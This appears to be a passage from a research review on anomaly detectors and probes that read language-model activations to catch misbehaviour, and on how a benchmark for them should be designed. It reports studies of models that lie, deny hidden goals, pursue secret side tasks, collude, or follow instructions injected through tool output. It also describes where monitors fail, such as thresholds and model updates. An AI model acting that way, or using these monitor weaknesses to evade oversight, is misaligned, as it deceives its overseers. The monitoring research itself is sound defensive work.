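A sensible default may still be hard to beat. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) tested a label-free method for choosing among 51 configurations, using data from three annual challenges. The method scored 0.2 and 1.4 points below a fixed default on two of the challenges and 1.7 points above it on the other, all within the margin of error.

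Some published comparisons avoid the problem by using information that a user would not have. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines the practice of using test labels to choose which stage of training to report for detectors of anomalous graphs. Choosing the best layer of a language model by its AUROC has the same flaw, because computing AUROC requires labels.

Ding and colleagues argue that OutFormer, a pretrained detector, makes detector selection unnecessary because it has no settings to tune. But users must still choose among pretrained detectors, and OutFormer's lead over its closest rivals on *ADBench* was not significant. OutFormer also combines predictions itself, scoring each point several times with different samples of the normal rows and of the features.

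### Putting scores on one scale

Detectors produce scores in different units, so averaging the raw scores can give arbitrary results. In the example with two clusters, kNN scored the points in the loose cluster at about 5 and the near outlier at about 3, while LOF scored them at about 1 and 6. The averages are 3 and 4.5, which correctly ranks the outlier higher. If the same coordinates were recorded in units a tenth the size, the kNN scores would become 50 and 30 and the LOF scores would stay the same. The averages would then be 25.5 and 18, and the outlier would rank below four hundred normal points.

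The usual remedy is to standardize each detector's scores by subtracting its mean score on normal data and dividing by the standard deviation. Over the 500 normal points, kNN has a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the loose cluster's standardized score is 0.5 and the near outlier's is −0.6. These values are the same whatever the units. If LOF's scores for normal points have a standard deviation of 0.1, the near outlier's standardized LOF score is 50, and it easily ranks first when the two detectors' scores are averaged.

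Averaging works here because LOF dominates the average and LOF is right. A detector that occasionally gives normal points extreme scores would dominate the average just as easily. Converting scores to ranks prevents this but discards information about how far each point stands out. Other methods convert scores to estimated probabilities, which keeps some of that information.

### What averaging and the maximum can gain

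Suppose two detectors each produce Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 for both normal points and anomalies, and anomalies score d higher on average. Each detector's AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so an AUROC of 0.80 means d = 1.19.

Averaging the two detectors' scores leaves the gap between the classes unchanged but reduces the spread within them, because the detectors' errors partly cancel. If each detector alone has a gap-to-spread ratio of d, and their scores have a correlation of r within each class, the average has a ratio of d × √(2/(1 + r)). As the number of such detectors grows, the ratio approaches d/√r.

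| Correlation within each class | Average of two detectors | Average of unlimited detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Adding detectors therefore helps little if they make the same mistakes. Applying the formula requires the correlations between detectors' scores on individual prompts, which Johnston and colleagues did not report.

Averaging can also hurt. If the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 are averaged with those of an uncorrelated detector that can't detect the anomaly, the AUROC falls to 0.84, because the second detector adds only noise. But if there are two equally common types of anomaly, and each detector has an AUROC of 0.92 on one type and 0.50 on the other, then each alone has a mean AUROC of (0.92 + 0.50)/2 = 0.71, while averaging their scores gives 0.84 on both types. In this example, averaging helps only if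 the type of anomaly isn't known in advance.

Taking the higher of the two scores works better in this last case. It gives an AUROC of 0.88, because a high score from one detector is no longer averaged with an ordinary score from the other. But when two uncorrelated detectors each have an AUROC of 0.80 on the same anomalies, averaging works better, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.85 for the maximum.

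### Weak members and diverse members

In *Less is More*, Rayana and Akoglu (2015) show how much weak members can harm an ensemble. They looked for unusual days in communication networks, such as days around changes of chief executive in the emails of the energy company Enron. Five detectors, each applied to two features of the network, gave ten rankings of the days, with average precision ranging from 0.06 to 0.73. Another ten rankings used less informative features.

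The researchers compared four ways of choosing which rankings to combine. One uses them all, and another increases diversity by adding the rankings that agree least with those already chosen. The other two, which the researchers developed and together call SELECT, select for agreement. The "vertical" method takes the average of all the scores as a provisional answer and adds a ranking only if it brings the ensemble closer to that answer. The "horizontal" method takes a majority vote on which days are anomalous and drops rankings that often place those days unexpectedly low.

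| Members combined | Average precision, 10 rankings | Average precision, 20 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Chosen for diversity | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| SELECT, vertical | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SELECT, horizontal | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Adding the ten weaker rankings hurt the full ensemble badly but hardly affected SELECT. Choosing rankings for diversity did worse than using all of them in six of eight settings with different data and features. A broken detector's ranking doesn't agree with the others, so selecting for disagreement tends to include it. When the researchers added randomly shuffled rankings, the ensemble chosen for diversity deteriorated fastest.

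The evidence for SELECT's own methods is weaker. Across the settings, they beat random ensembles of the same size by 0.4 to 2.4 standard deviations, and several settings use the same underlying data. Selecting detectors by agreement can also remove useful ones. In the study by Johnston and colleagues, detectors using probe shift or attribution with LOF did better than guessing on the sentiment task that Llama learned, while most others did not. A method that keeps the detectors closest to the majority could easily have dropped those two.

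*LSCP* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) chooses detectors separately for each test point, because a detector may be good in one region of the data and poor in another. It finds the nearest training points and checks which detectors agree best there with a provisional answer, such as the maximum of all the detectors' scores. It then uses only those detectors to score the test point.

The best variant had the highest AUROC of 11 methods on 13 of 20 datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.772 for both the plain average and maximum. A much simpler method, which divides the detectors randomly into five groups, takes the maximum in each group and averages the results, also had a mean of 0.776. No difference between any two methods was significant by the Nemenyi test. All 50 detectors were versions of LOF with different numbers of neighbors, so they probably made similar mistakes, which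 would leave little to gain from combining them.

The plain average and maximum tied overall but differed on individual datasets. The average led by 0.736 to 0.659 on breast cancer data, and the maximum led by 0.638 to 0.510 on a dataset of diseased trees. So the best way to combine detectors depends on the dataset, as does the best detector.

### Combining layers and features of a language model

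The most natural way to combine detectors on activations is to apply the same detector to every layer and merge the scores. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reports that the last layer of a text model is rarely the best for recognizing unfamiliar text, and proposes merging anomaly scores from all layers without using labels.

Johnston and colleagues also merged scores across layers. The table compares the average AUROC of the individual layers with the AUROC of the merged score on tasks where the model had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob.

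| Model, detector and task | Average of single layers | Layers merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, LOF, multiplication | 0.848 | 0.993 |
| Mistral, LOF, hemisphere | 0.732 | 0.846 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis, modular addition | 0.867 | 0.964 |
| Llama, normalizing flow density, addition | 0.475 | 0.489 |

The gains from merging are large where the individual layers work moderately well, which suggests that different layers make partly different mistakes. In the last row, the single layers average below chance and merging does not help. The merged score can be lower than the best layer's, as in the third row, where one layer reached 1.000. However, merging requires no labels.

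Merging different kinds of features was less successful. Although attribution sometimes worked where activations failed, combining the two did not help.

One possible reason is that Johnston and colleagues joined the two sets of features into a single vector. A layer of these models has 4,096 activations and 32 attention heads. Suppose there is one attribution feature per head and all the features are independent. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal prompt then averages 4,096 for the activations, with a standard deviation of about 91, and 32 for the attribution features, with a standard deviation of 8. An anomaly that raises the attribution part by 5 standard deviations adds 40 to the total, which is less than half of the total's standard deviation. If the two distances were instead standardized and then averaged, the same anomaly would raise the average by 3.5 standard deviations.

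The results for Mistral allow a rough estimate of the gain from combining features. Over eight tasks, LOF had a mean AUROC of 0.827 on activations and 0.831 on attribution features. The Gaussian formula, applied to each task, predicts that averaging the two scores would give a mean AUROC of about 0.88 if they are uncorrelated within each class, and 0.86 if they correlate at 0.6. Always choosing the better of the two would give 0.89. These predictions depend on the Gaussian assumption, but they suggest that the failure of one simple combination is only weak evidence against combining features.

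### Many probes, one false-alarm budget

Natarajan and colleagues suggest running several probes, each specialized for one type of deception, but they did not test such an ensemble. If the probes are linear and read the same layer, averaging their scores gives another linear probe, whose weights are the average of theirs. The average therefore cannot beat the best single linear probe for the same mixture of lies.

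*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 linear directions that encode deception, depending on the model, by repeatedly finding a direction, removing it from the activations and looking for another. These directions all separate the same honest and deceptive arguments, and one probe can already use all of them together, so the result likewise does not mean that different lies need different probes.

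Raising an alarm when any probe's score is high can do more than a single linear probe, but every added probe can cause false alarms. If ten independent probes together are allowed to flag 1% of harmless responses, each can flag only about 0.1%. The table shows the effect under the Gaussian assumption when one probe matches the lie and the other nine do not respond to it.

| AUROC of the matched probe | Lies caught alone, 1% false alarms | Lies caught with nine others, 1% in total |
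|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 4% |
| 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

The gain from matching has to make up for this loss. Natarajan and colleagues' best single probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721. A probe with Gaussian scores and that AUROC would catch about 7% of lies with 1% false alarms. For ten independent specialized probes to do as well, the matched one would need an AUROC of about 0.86. The matched probes averaged 0.797, and even that is an overestimate.

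Real probes overlap, which makes the comparison less unfavorable. The 16 specialized probes formed four groups, with similar scores within each group. If they acted like four independent probes, each could flag 0.25% of harmless responses, and the required AUROC would fall to about 0.81. It would fall further if probes could partly detect the lies that other probes specialize in.

Statistical methods for multiple tests can use that overlap. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) converts each score into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of known normal examples that score at least as high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard rule, would raise an alarm if any one of the ten p-values is at most 0.1%, or any two are at most 0.2%, and so on up to all ten being at most 1%. If the probes are independent, the overall false alarm rate is still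 at most 1%, but several moderately high scores can now trigger an alarm together.

Thresholds this strict require a lot of harmless data. With 999 normal examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, so a single probe could raise an alarm only if it scored an input above all of them. The paper also warns that the usual guarantee covers only the average over all possible sets of normal examples, but a user has only one set.

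Any test of the proposal should therefore compare an ensemble with a single probe at the same total false-alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares individual monitors in this way. Three versions of a linear probe caught 26% to 37% of cases, at best about one percentage point more than the model's own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate.

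### Measured combinations of probes

The closest published measurements combine layers instead of types of deception. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) averages logistic probes from five neighboring layers to detect AI agents that secretly cooperate. On unfamiliar kinds of collusion, the combination had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.87, 0.78 and 0.60 on four models. Small neural-network probes on single layers averaged 0.56, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.57. The probes also differ in design, so the gap may not come from combining layers.

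*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging probes from several layers with using a single probe that reads the layers jointly. The probes had to detect agents that had been instructed to complete a hidden side task while working for a user. On the open-weight model Kimi K3, averaging linear probes from up to six layers gave an AUROC of 0.89, and averaging small neural networks gave 0.94. Two designs that read the layers and tokens together reached 0.98. On the other larger models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of one another, so joint reading clearly helped only on Kimi K3 in this test.

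Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained each probe on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, covering several types of deception, so that one probe with one threshold could replace many. Performance on the hidden-task test was still improving when they reached the full dataset. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in question than Kimi K3 did by reading the agent's actions. The researchers set every detector's threshold on the test data itself, which makes the absolute detection rates somewhat optimistic.

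The broad probes also worked on most of eight fine-tuned models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them built by Cooney and colleagues. The probe that uses a small transformer to read layers and tokens together had a median AUROC of 0.91. A simpler method, which measures how strongly the model tends toward admitting the lie when asked, had the same median.

Detectors can also work in sequence. Kramár and colleagues used a probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model, so most of the expense comes from the cases passed on.

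## What a benchmark for activation detectors would have to test

Most experiments on activations have compared a few detectors on a few tasks, using one or two models. When the detectors have similar average scores, experiments this small can rarely show whether they perform equally well on each task, fail on the same tasks, or change rank from task to task. To find out, researchers would have to run every detector on every task and measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the detector, the task, and the combination of the two.

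### Splitting up the variation

One can write a detector's AUROC on a task as a sum of four terms:

AUROC = overall mean + task effect + detector effect + interaction

The task effect is that task's average over all detectors minus the overall mean. The detector effect is that detector's average over all tasks minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of the score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. In the invented example of rank reversal, the overall mean is 0.775, and Task 1 and detector A both average 0.78. The overall mean and the two effects therefore add up to 0.785 for A on Task 1. A's actual score there is 0.95, so the interaction is 0.165.

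The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of each effect. The first three rows use the invented scores for a tie, a reversal and a shared failure. The remaining rows use the scores that Johnston and colleagues published for models that answer differently for Alice and Bob. Those scores cover five tasks for Llama and six for Mistral, with Mistral's arithmetic tasks averaged into one.

| Scores | Task | Detector | Interaction |
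|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tie | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Invented rank reversal | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.139 |
| Invented shared failure | 0.175 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Llama, six leading detectors | 0.215 | 0.011 | 0.052 |
| Llama, all eight detectors | 0.190 | 0.084 | 0.094 |
| Mistral, LOF on three kinds of features | 0.183 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

Among Llama's six leading detectors, the task accounts for 94% of the variance and the interaction for 5%, so the detectors fail on nearly the same tasks. On Mistral the interaction accounts for 23%, so the choice of features mattered much more there. Adding two weak detectors to the Llama comparison nearly doubles the interaction, so researchers should also calculate the variance split for the leading detectors alone.

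The size of an effect in AUROC matters more than its share of the variance. In the invented tie, the interaction makes up 74% of the variance but amounts to only about 0.01 AUROC. The interaction estimate also includes random error, because each detector has only one score per task. Repeating each test with fresh prompts would separate the interaction from the error. With 500 normal and 500 anomalous prompts, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014, which is small enough to detect a reversal of 0.05 in each direction.

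An interaction can also arise when one detector beats another on every task, but by different amounts. The last step is therefore to look for pairs of detectors in which each significantly beats the other on some tasks.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal this way, though among auditing tools rather than activation detectors. An AI agent was given different tools for discovering a model's hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified a model's bias toward animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and its excessive deference to users in 17. With summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified the animal welfare bias in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The overall success rates, 35.5% with chat alone and 30.9% with Petri summaries, don't show that the better tool depended on the behavior.

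### Models, layers and training sets

A full design would also vary the model, the layer and the data used to fit the detector. Adding detectors or layers takes little extra work, because researchers can save a model's activations once and reuse them. Each new model or task requires new activations and new labels.

A benchmark should vary the amount of fitting data and how closely it resembles the normal test data, since unfamiliar harmless text sharply reduced some detectors' scores. Erik Jenner and colleagues also list access to unlabeled untrusted inputs as a factor that changes the difficulty. The benchmark should separately rank detectors that have this access, such as the quantum entropy method.

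In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) crossed such factors for lie detection on four language models. They varied the number of accessible layers, the number of training queries from 100 to 3,000, and the size of the probe. Access to a first hidden layer mattered most. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, larger probes helped, but access to more layers did not always help.

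At each combination, they kept only the best score among several probe designs. That suits their purpose of estimating what an auditor could achieve with given resources. A benchmark of detectors would need to keep all the scores, because the best scores alone don't show reversals.

### How many tasks are enough

The Nemenyi test's critical difference, q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N) for k detectors and N tasks, gives a first estimate of how far apart two detectors' average ranks must be to differ significantly. At the 5% level, q is 3.16 for ten detectors and 3.35 for 14. With ten detectors and ten tasks, the gap would have to be about 4.3 ranks, almost half the length of the ranking. With 14 detectors, the required gap is 2.6 ranks on *ADBench*'s 57 datasets and 0.4 on *MACRODATA*'s 2,446.

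Solving the formula for N gives the number of tasks at which a gap becomes significant:

| Detectors | Gap of 2 ranks | Gap of 1 rank | Gap of 0.5 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 38 | 149 |
| 10 | 46 | 184 | 735 |
| 14 | 99 | 394 | 1,575 |

Dropping weak detectors after a pilot study would therefore save a lot of work. These numbers are minimums, because if the true gap is exactly as large as the threshold, the test will miss it about half the time. For tabular data, Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets.

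The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks built on one model share its feature space, so a detector that suits the model may do well on all of them. If each model has m tasks, and the differences between detectors correlate at r across tasks on the same model, then N tasks carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.2, 100 tasks are equivalent to about 21 independent tasks if they are spread over five models, and about 56 if they are spread over 20. For ten detectors, the gap needed for significance is 3.0 ranks with five models and 1.8 with 20.

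To detect a reversal, where one detector leads on one type of misbehavior and the other leads on a second type, a benchmark needs enough tasks of each type. Suppose the difference in AUROC between the two detectors varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of 0.10 on one type, researchers need about 10 tasks of that type. For a lead of 0.05, they need about 34. They need the same number of tasks of the other type to detect an equal lead there.

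### Which anomaly type each misbehavior might produce

On tabular data, the type of anomaly partly determines which detector works best. If the same is true of activations, knowing what type of anomaly each misbehavior produces would help a user choose a detector. Nobody has established such a mapping, so the one in the table is a hypothesis.

| Anomaly type | Possible source | Reason to expect it |
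|---|---|---|
| Global | Jailbreaks that add gibberish | The input differs from all trusted data in many ways at once |
| Clustered | Backdoors with a fixed trigger | The same trigger shifts every affected input in a similar way |
| Local | Deliberately poor answers on a test | The activations stay close to those for honest answers on the same subject |
| Dependency | Lies about known facts | The model represents the true answer but prepares to give another, and these rarely occur together |

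Researchers could check which type of anomaly a benchmark contains by measuring the geometry of its labeled examples. Global anomalies should be far from all trusted points, and clustered ones should be closer to one another than to trusted points. Local anomalies should be only slightly farther from trusted points than usual, but in a region where trusted points lie close together. A classifier should be able to identify dependency anomalies if it can combine features, but not if it considers each feature separately.

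The result for dependency anomalies will depend on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier example, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and the values 1.5 and −1.5 were unusual only in combination. Replacing the features with their sum and difference makes the same point an extreme value on the difference alone, 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. Researchers would have to choose the features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, before running the test.

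A second check would be to inject artificial anomalies of each type into trusted activations and see which type produces a ranking of detectors closest to the ranking on real misbehavior. Han and colleagues' methods for generating these anomalies would need much weaker settings. With 4,096 independent features, increasing the variance by just 5% would give Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of 0.94. At the factor of 5 they use for local anomalies, the detectors would all score too close to perfect to compare.

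A benchmark should also test how many labeled examples a probe needs. If backdoors produce clustered anomalies, a few examples should be enough to detect them, whereas a probe for local anomalies should improve slowly as labels are added. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers should identify each misbehavior's anomaly type on some of its tasks and test the predicted ranking of detectors on others. They should also repeat the classification at several layers, since a jailbreak might be a global anomaly early in the network and a clustered one later.

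### Comparing detectors within scenarios

In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues argue against averaging results across very different applications. They illustrate the problem with a trivial detector, Quantiles, which counts how many of a point's features fall below the 5th percentile or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On *ADBench*, Quantiles ranked second among five detectors, ahead of three established ones, though it did not differ significantly from any of the others. But it cannot detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal data, because none of the point's features is extreme.

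Their solution is to compare detectors within scenarios. A scenario is a group of applications with the same structural properties, which are the requirements that substantially affect the choice of datasets, the design of the detector or the evaluation. These include the type and frequency of anomalies, the available labels and whether detection must happen in real time. Applications from different fields can belong to the same scenario. For instance, intensive care requires immediate alarms and few misses, and it could share a scenario with an application in another field that has the same requirements.

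For language models, one scenario might be blocking a backdoored response before the user sees it, using a detector fitted only on trusted data. Another might be searching a month of saved conversations for deception, where the detector can learn from the whole unlabeled batch. How detectors rank in one scenario is weak evidence of how they rank in the other, even if both use the same model.

Röchner and colleagues acknowledge that an overall average gives researchers a common reference point and makes cherry-picking harder. Dividing a benchmark into scenarios also leaves fewer tasks in each. If *ADBench*'s 57 datasets were spread evenly over six scenarios, two of 14 detectors would need average ranks about 6.4 apart within a scenario to differ significantly, compared with 2.6 across the whole benchmark. Röchner and colleagues partly allow for this by defining a scenario only when it covers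 a minimum number of applications, and they suggest that researchers consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike.

Anomaly type is an awkward property to include in the definition of a scenario, because users often don't know it in advance. A benchmark for language models would be more useful if it defined scenarios by what users do know, such as the available data and the consequences of an alarm, and then tested whether anomaly type explains the remaining differences in detector performance.

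### Showing that the model misbehaved

A benchmark needs correct labels, which are hard to get for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives several reasons why a false statement may not be strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

One possibility is that the model is acting on a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without considering what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to mislead them.

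The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

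Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, it kept to this identity under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed the model's beliefs about itself. Some of the false statements about identity that researchers have used to test probes may therefore not have been lies.

Training a model to lie does not remove these problems. Cooney and colleagues took models trained to conceal a belief about the user's gender and gave them tasks where the belief mattered, such as translating a sentence into a language with gendered verb forms. A model from *Liars' Bench* that supposedly believed its user was male acted on this in 49% of cases. Cooney and colleagues' own models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. No model would score 100%, because some answers that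 ignore gender are acceptable, but the low rates leave some doubt about whether the models held the belief every time they denied it.

Verification also biases the sample, because researchers can include a lie only if they can recognize it. The lies that are hardest to detect may therefore never enter the benchmark. If a benchmark contains only lies revealed in the model's written reasoning, it cannot show whether a detector would catch deception that such reasoning leaves out.

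Testing an anomaly detector requires less evidence about the model's intent than testing a lie detector. If a name triggers a reflexive answer, that answer has a different cause than usual, so an anomaly detector should flag it whether or not the model means to deceive. A benchmark could therefore label separately whether the behavior occurred, whether the model knew the right answer, and whether it was trying to mislead.

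*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) shows how to establish some of this. For sycophancy, it keeps a wrong answer only if the same model answers correctly without a misleading cue and switches to the answer the cue suggests when the cue is added. For specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is judged, two experts must agree on the label.

When honesty is a matter of degree, a benchmark should report results under several definitions of it. Casademunt and colleagues scored censored models' answers on overall honesty, the share of relevant facts they mentioned, and the number of facts they contradicted. Their main test leaves out answers where these measures conflict. They also report results under a stricter definition and a broader one that includes every answer, so readers can see whether a detector works only on clear cases.

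### Ruling out surface cues

A detector may respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the misbehavior, as happened with the names in the quirky datasets. Yang and colleagues remove differences in subject by pairing a normal and a misbehaving response to the same request. Researchers could also give the trigger to a model that never learned to act on it. If a detector still separates the triggered inputs, it is detecting the trigger itself. Harmless requests written as role-play or gibberish would be a similar check for jailbreaks.

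A detector that reads only the text is another useful control. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so any information they contain is in principle recoverable from that text, though activations may make it easier to extract. In a test of recognizing high-stakes requests, a text-based monitor nearly matched an activation probe without access to activations, with an AUROC of 0.940 against 0.945. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.957. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, however, the combination caught 64% of the requests, compared with 38% for the text monitor alone.

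### Turning scores into alarms

A user must choose a threshold before seeing the new data, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a good threshold exists. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, which measures whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. At a threshold set on separate data to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. When the threshold was set to allow 10% false alarms, the main activation monitor flagged 18.7% of the cases with safe attempts. The sample is small and covers one model, but AUROC alone would not have shown either problem.

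Setting a threshold reliably takes a minimum amount of normal data. Suppose the user sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent normal examples. The chance that more than 5% of future normal examples will exceed it is 0.95ᵐ. This chance falls below 5% when m reaches 59, so the user needs at least 59 examples to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. For a rate of at most 1%, the same confidence requires 299 examples. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent normal examples, so the procedure set no threshold.

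A benchmark should count false alarms per task or conversation, as well as per prompt, because an agent may take many steps to complete one task and a false alarm at any step can interrupt it. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one and a 20-step task has a 64% chance. Keeping the rate for a 20-step task at 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per step.

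Measuring recall at a low false alarm rate can change which detector looks better. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals, concentrating on false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. When the retraining concentrated on rates below 5%, recall fell from 72% to 57%. A detector chosen for its AUROC could therefore be the wrong choice for a user who can tolerate few false alarms, but training for low false alarm rates doesn't always help.

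### Testing again after a model update

Companies often change a model after training a detector for it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, applied up to 12 kinds of update to each, and tested the unchanged probes again. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

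| Update | Share of tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% |
| LoRA | 43% |
| QLoRA | 54% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Large drops occurred in 57% of tests of probes for private information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe that distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The 2,520 tests are far from independent, because they come from two models and four kinds of probe, tested at different layers and with different samples of training data.

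AUROC understated how much the model updates affected alarms. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 0.10. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still present but represented differently. In a smaller test of repairs, realigning the activations without labels fixed all 111 probes that needed repair.

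Duan did not test detectors trained only on normal data. After fine-tuning, these detectors might flag everything as anomalous, but users could refit them on the updated model without new labels. A benchmark should test each detector before an update, immediately after it, and again after whatever repair the user could practically make, since the ranking might differ each time.

### What the existing suites cover

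Several existing suites have some of the necessary parts. *cupbearer* is a Python library that gives anomaly detection tasks and detectors a common interface, so researchers can run any new detector on all the existing tasks. It includes only a few tasks and detectors.

| Suite | Tasks | Models | Misbehavior | What has a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky datasets | 10 sets of questions | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Using a faulty rule for some names | Each prompt |
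| *cupbearer* | A few, and users can add more | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Each input |
| Liars' Bench | Several kinds of prompted and trained lies | Four, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Lying | Each response |
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | 1,505 pairs of responses | None supplied, because it tests monitors that read text | Safety violations, sycophancy, specification gaming | Each response |
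| *AuditBench* | 14 hidden behaviors | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Flattery, secret loyalties and others | Each model |

The quirky datasets are the only ones in the table on which researchers have compared many anomaly detectors, but half of their tasks are arithmetic. *Liars' Bench* has more realistic lies and larger models, though not every lie is available on every model. For instance, a survey by Cooney and colleagues lists only versions of Llama 3.3 70B as models that deny being able to decode a hidden instruction.

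*AutoMonitor-Bench* covers the widest range of misbehavior, but some of its responses come from older datasets. A researcher could record a model's activations while it reads those responses, but these activations may differ from those of a model that is itself misbehaving.

*AuditBench* has the best design for studying how training affects detection. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to instill each behavior and two to train the models not to confess, giving four versions of each behavior. But all 56 models share one base model, and the labels identify which model has a behavior, not which responses show it. The researchers already use a language model to rate how strongly individual responses show the behavior, so they could probably add labels for responses.

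Measuring the interaction requires testing backdoors, jailbreaks, sandbagging and lies on the same set of models, which none of these suites does. A benchmark could use *cupbearer*'s interface to combine tasks from the other suites, and add new tasks to fill the gaps.

Even a complete set of tasks might not represent the misbehavior that matters most. Jenner and colleagues worry that tasks with known answers may all be poor substitutes for realistic ones. For example, a backdoored model has already produced its bad behavior during training, while a scheming model might misbehave for the first time after deployment. They suggest using many benchmarks that each isolate one difficulty, and making them harder by attacking the detectors.

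### Results that would settle the question

The most direct test is whether knowing the type of misbehavior helps a user choose a detector. Researchers would find the best detector for each type on half of the tasks, then check on the other half whether these detectors beat using the best overall detector for every type. On Bouman and colleagues' tabular datasets, choosing a detector for each group of datasets raised the mean AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81, but the detectors were chosen and scored on the same datasets.

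A gain of at least 0.03 on new tasks and new models would show that the pattern seen in tabular data carries over to activations. The evidence would be stronger if anomaly type, measured in advance, predicted which detectors did best. If the gain appeared only on new tasks for the same model, detector rankings would still reverse, but users would have to run the comparison on their own model.

Either of two results would count against transfer. The first is that one detector has a significantly better average rank than all the others and does not lose significantly on any type of misbehavior. The second is that the leading detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, and choosing a detector by type of misbehavior gains less than about 0.01.

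If the anomaly detectors all fail on the same task, a probe trained on labeled examples of that task would help explain why. A successful probe would show that the activations contain the necessary information and that the detectors failed to use it. If the probe also failed, researchers should try other features or layers before trying more detectors.

The test should also exclude whole types of misbehavior from the data used to train probes or tune detectors. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a text monitor on up to 153,581 examples of known misbehavior, and it improved mainly at catching similar misbehavior. A detector that does best only on the types it was trained on would not be the best choice for catching new types.
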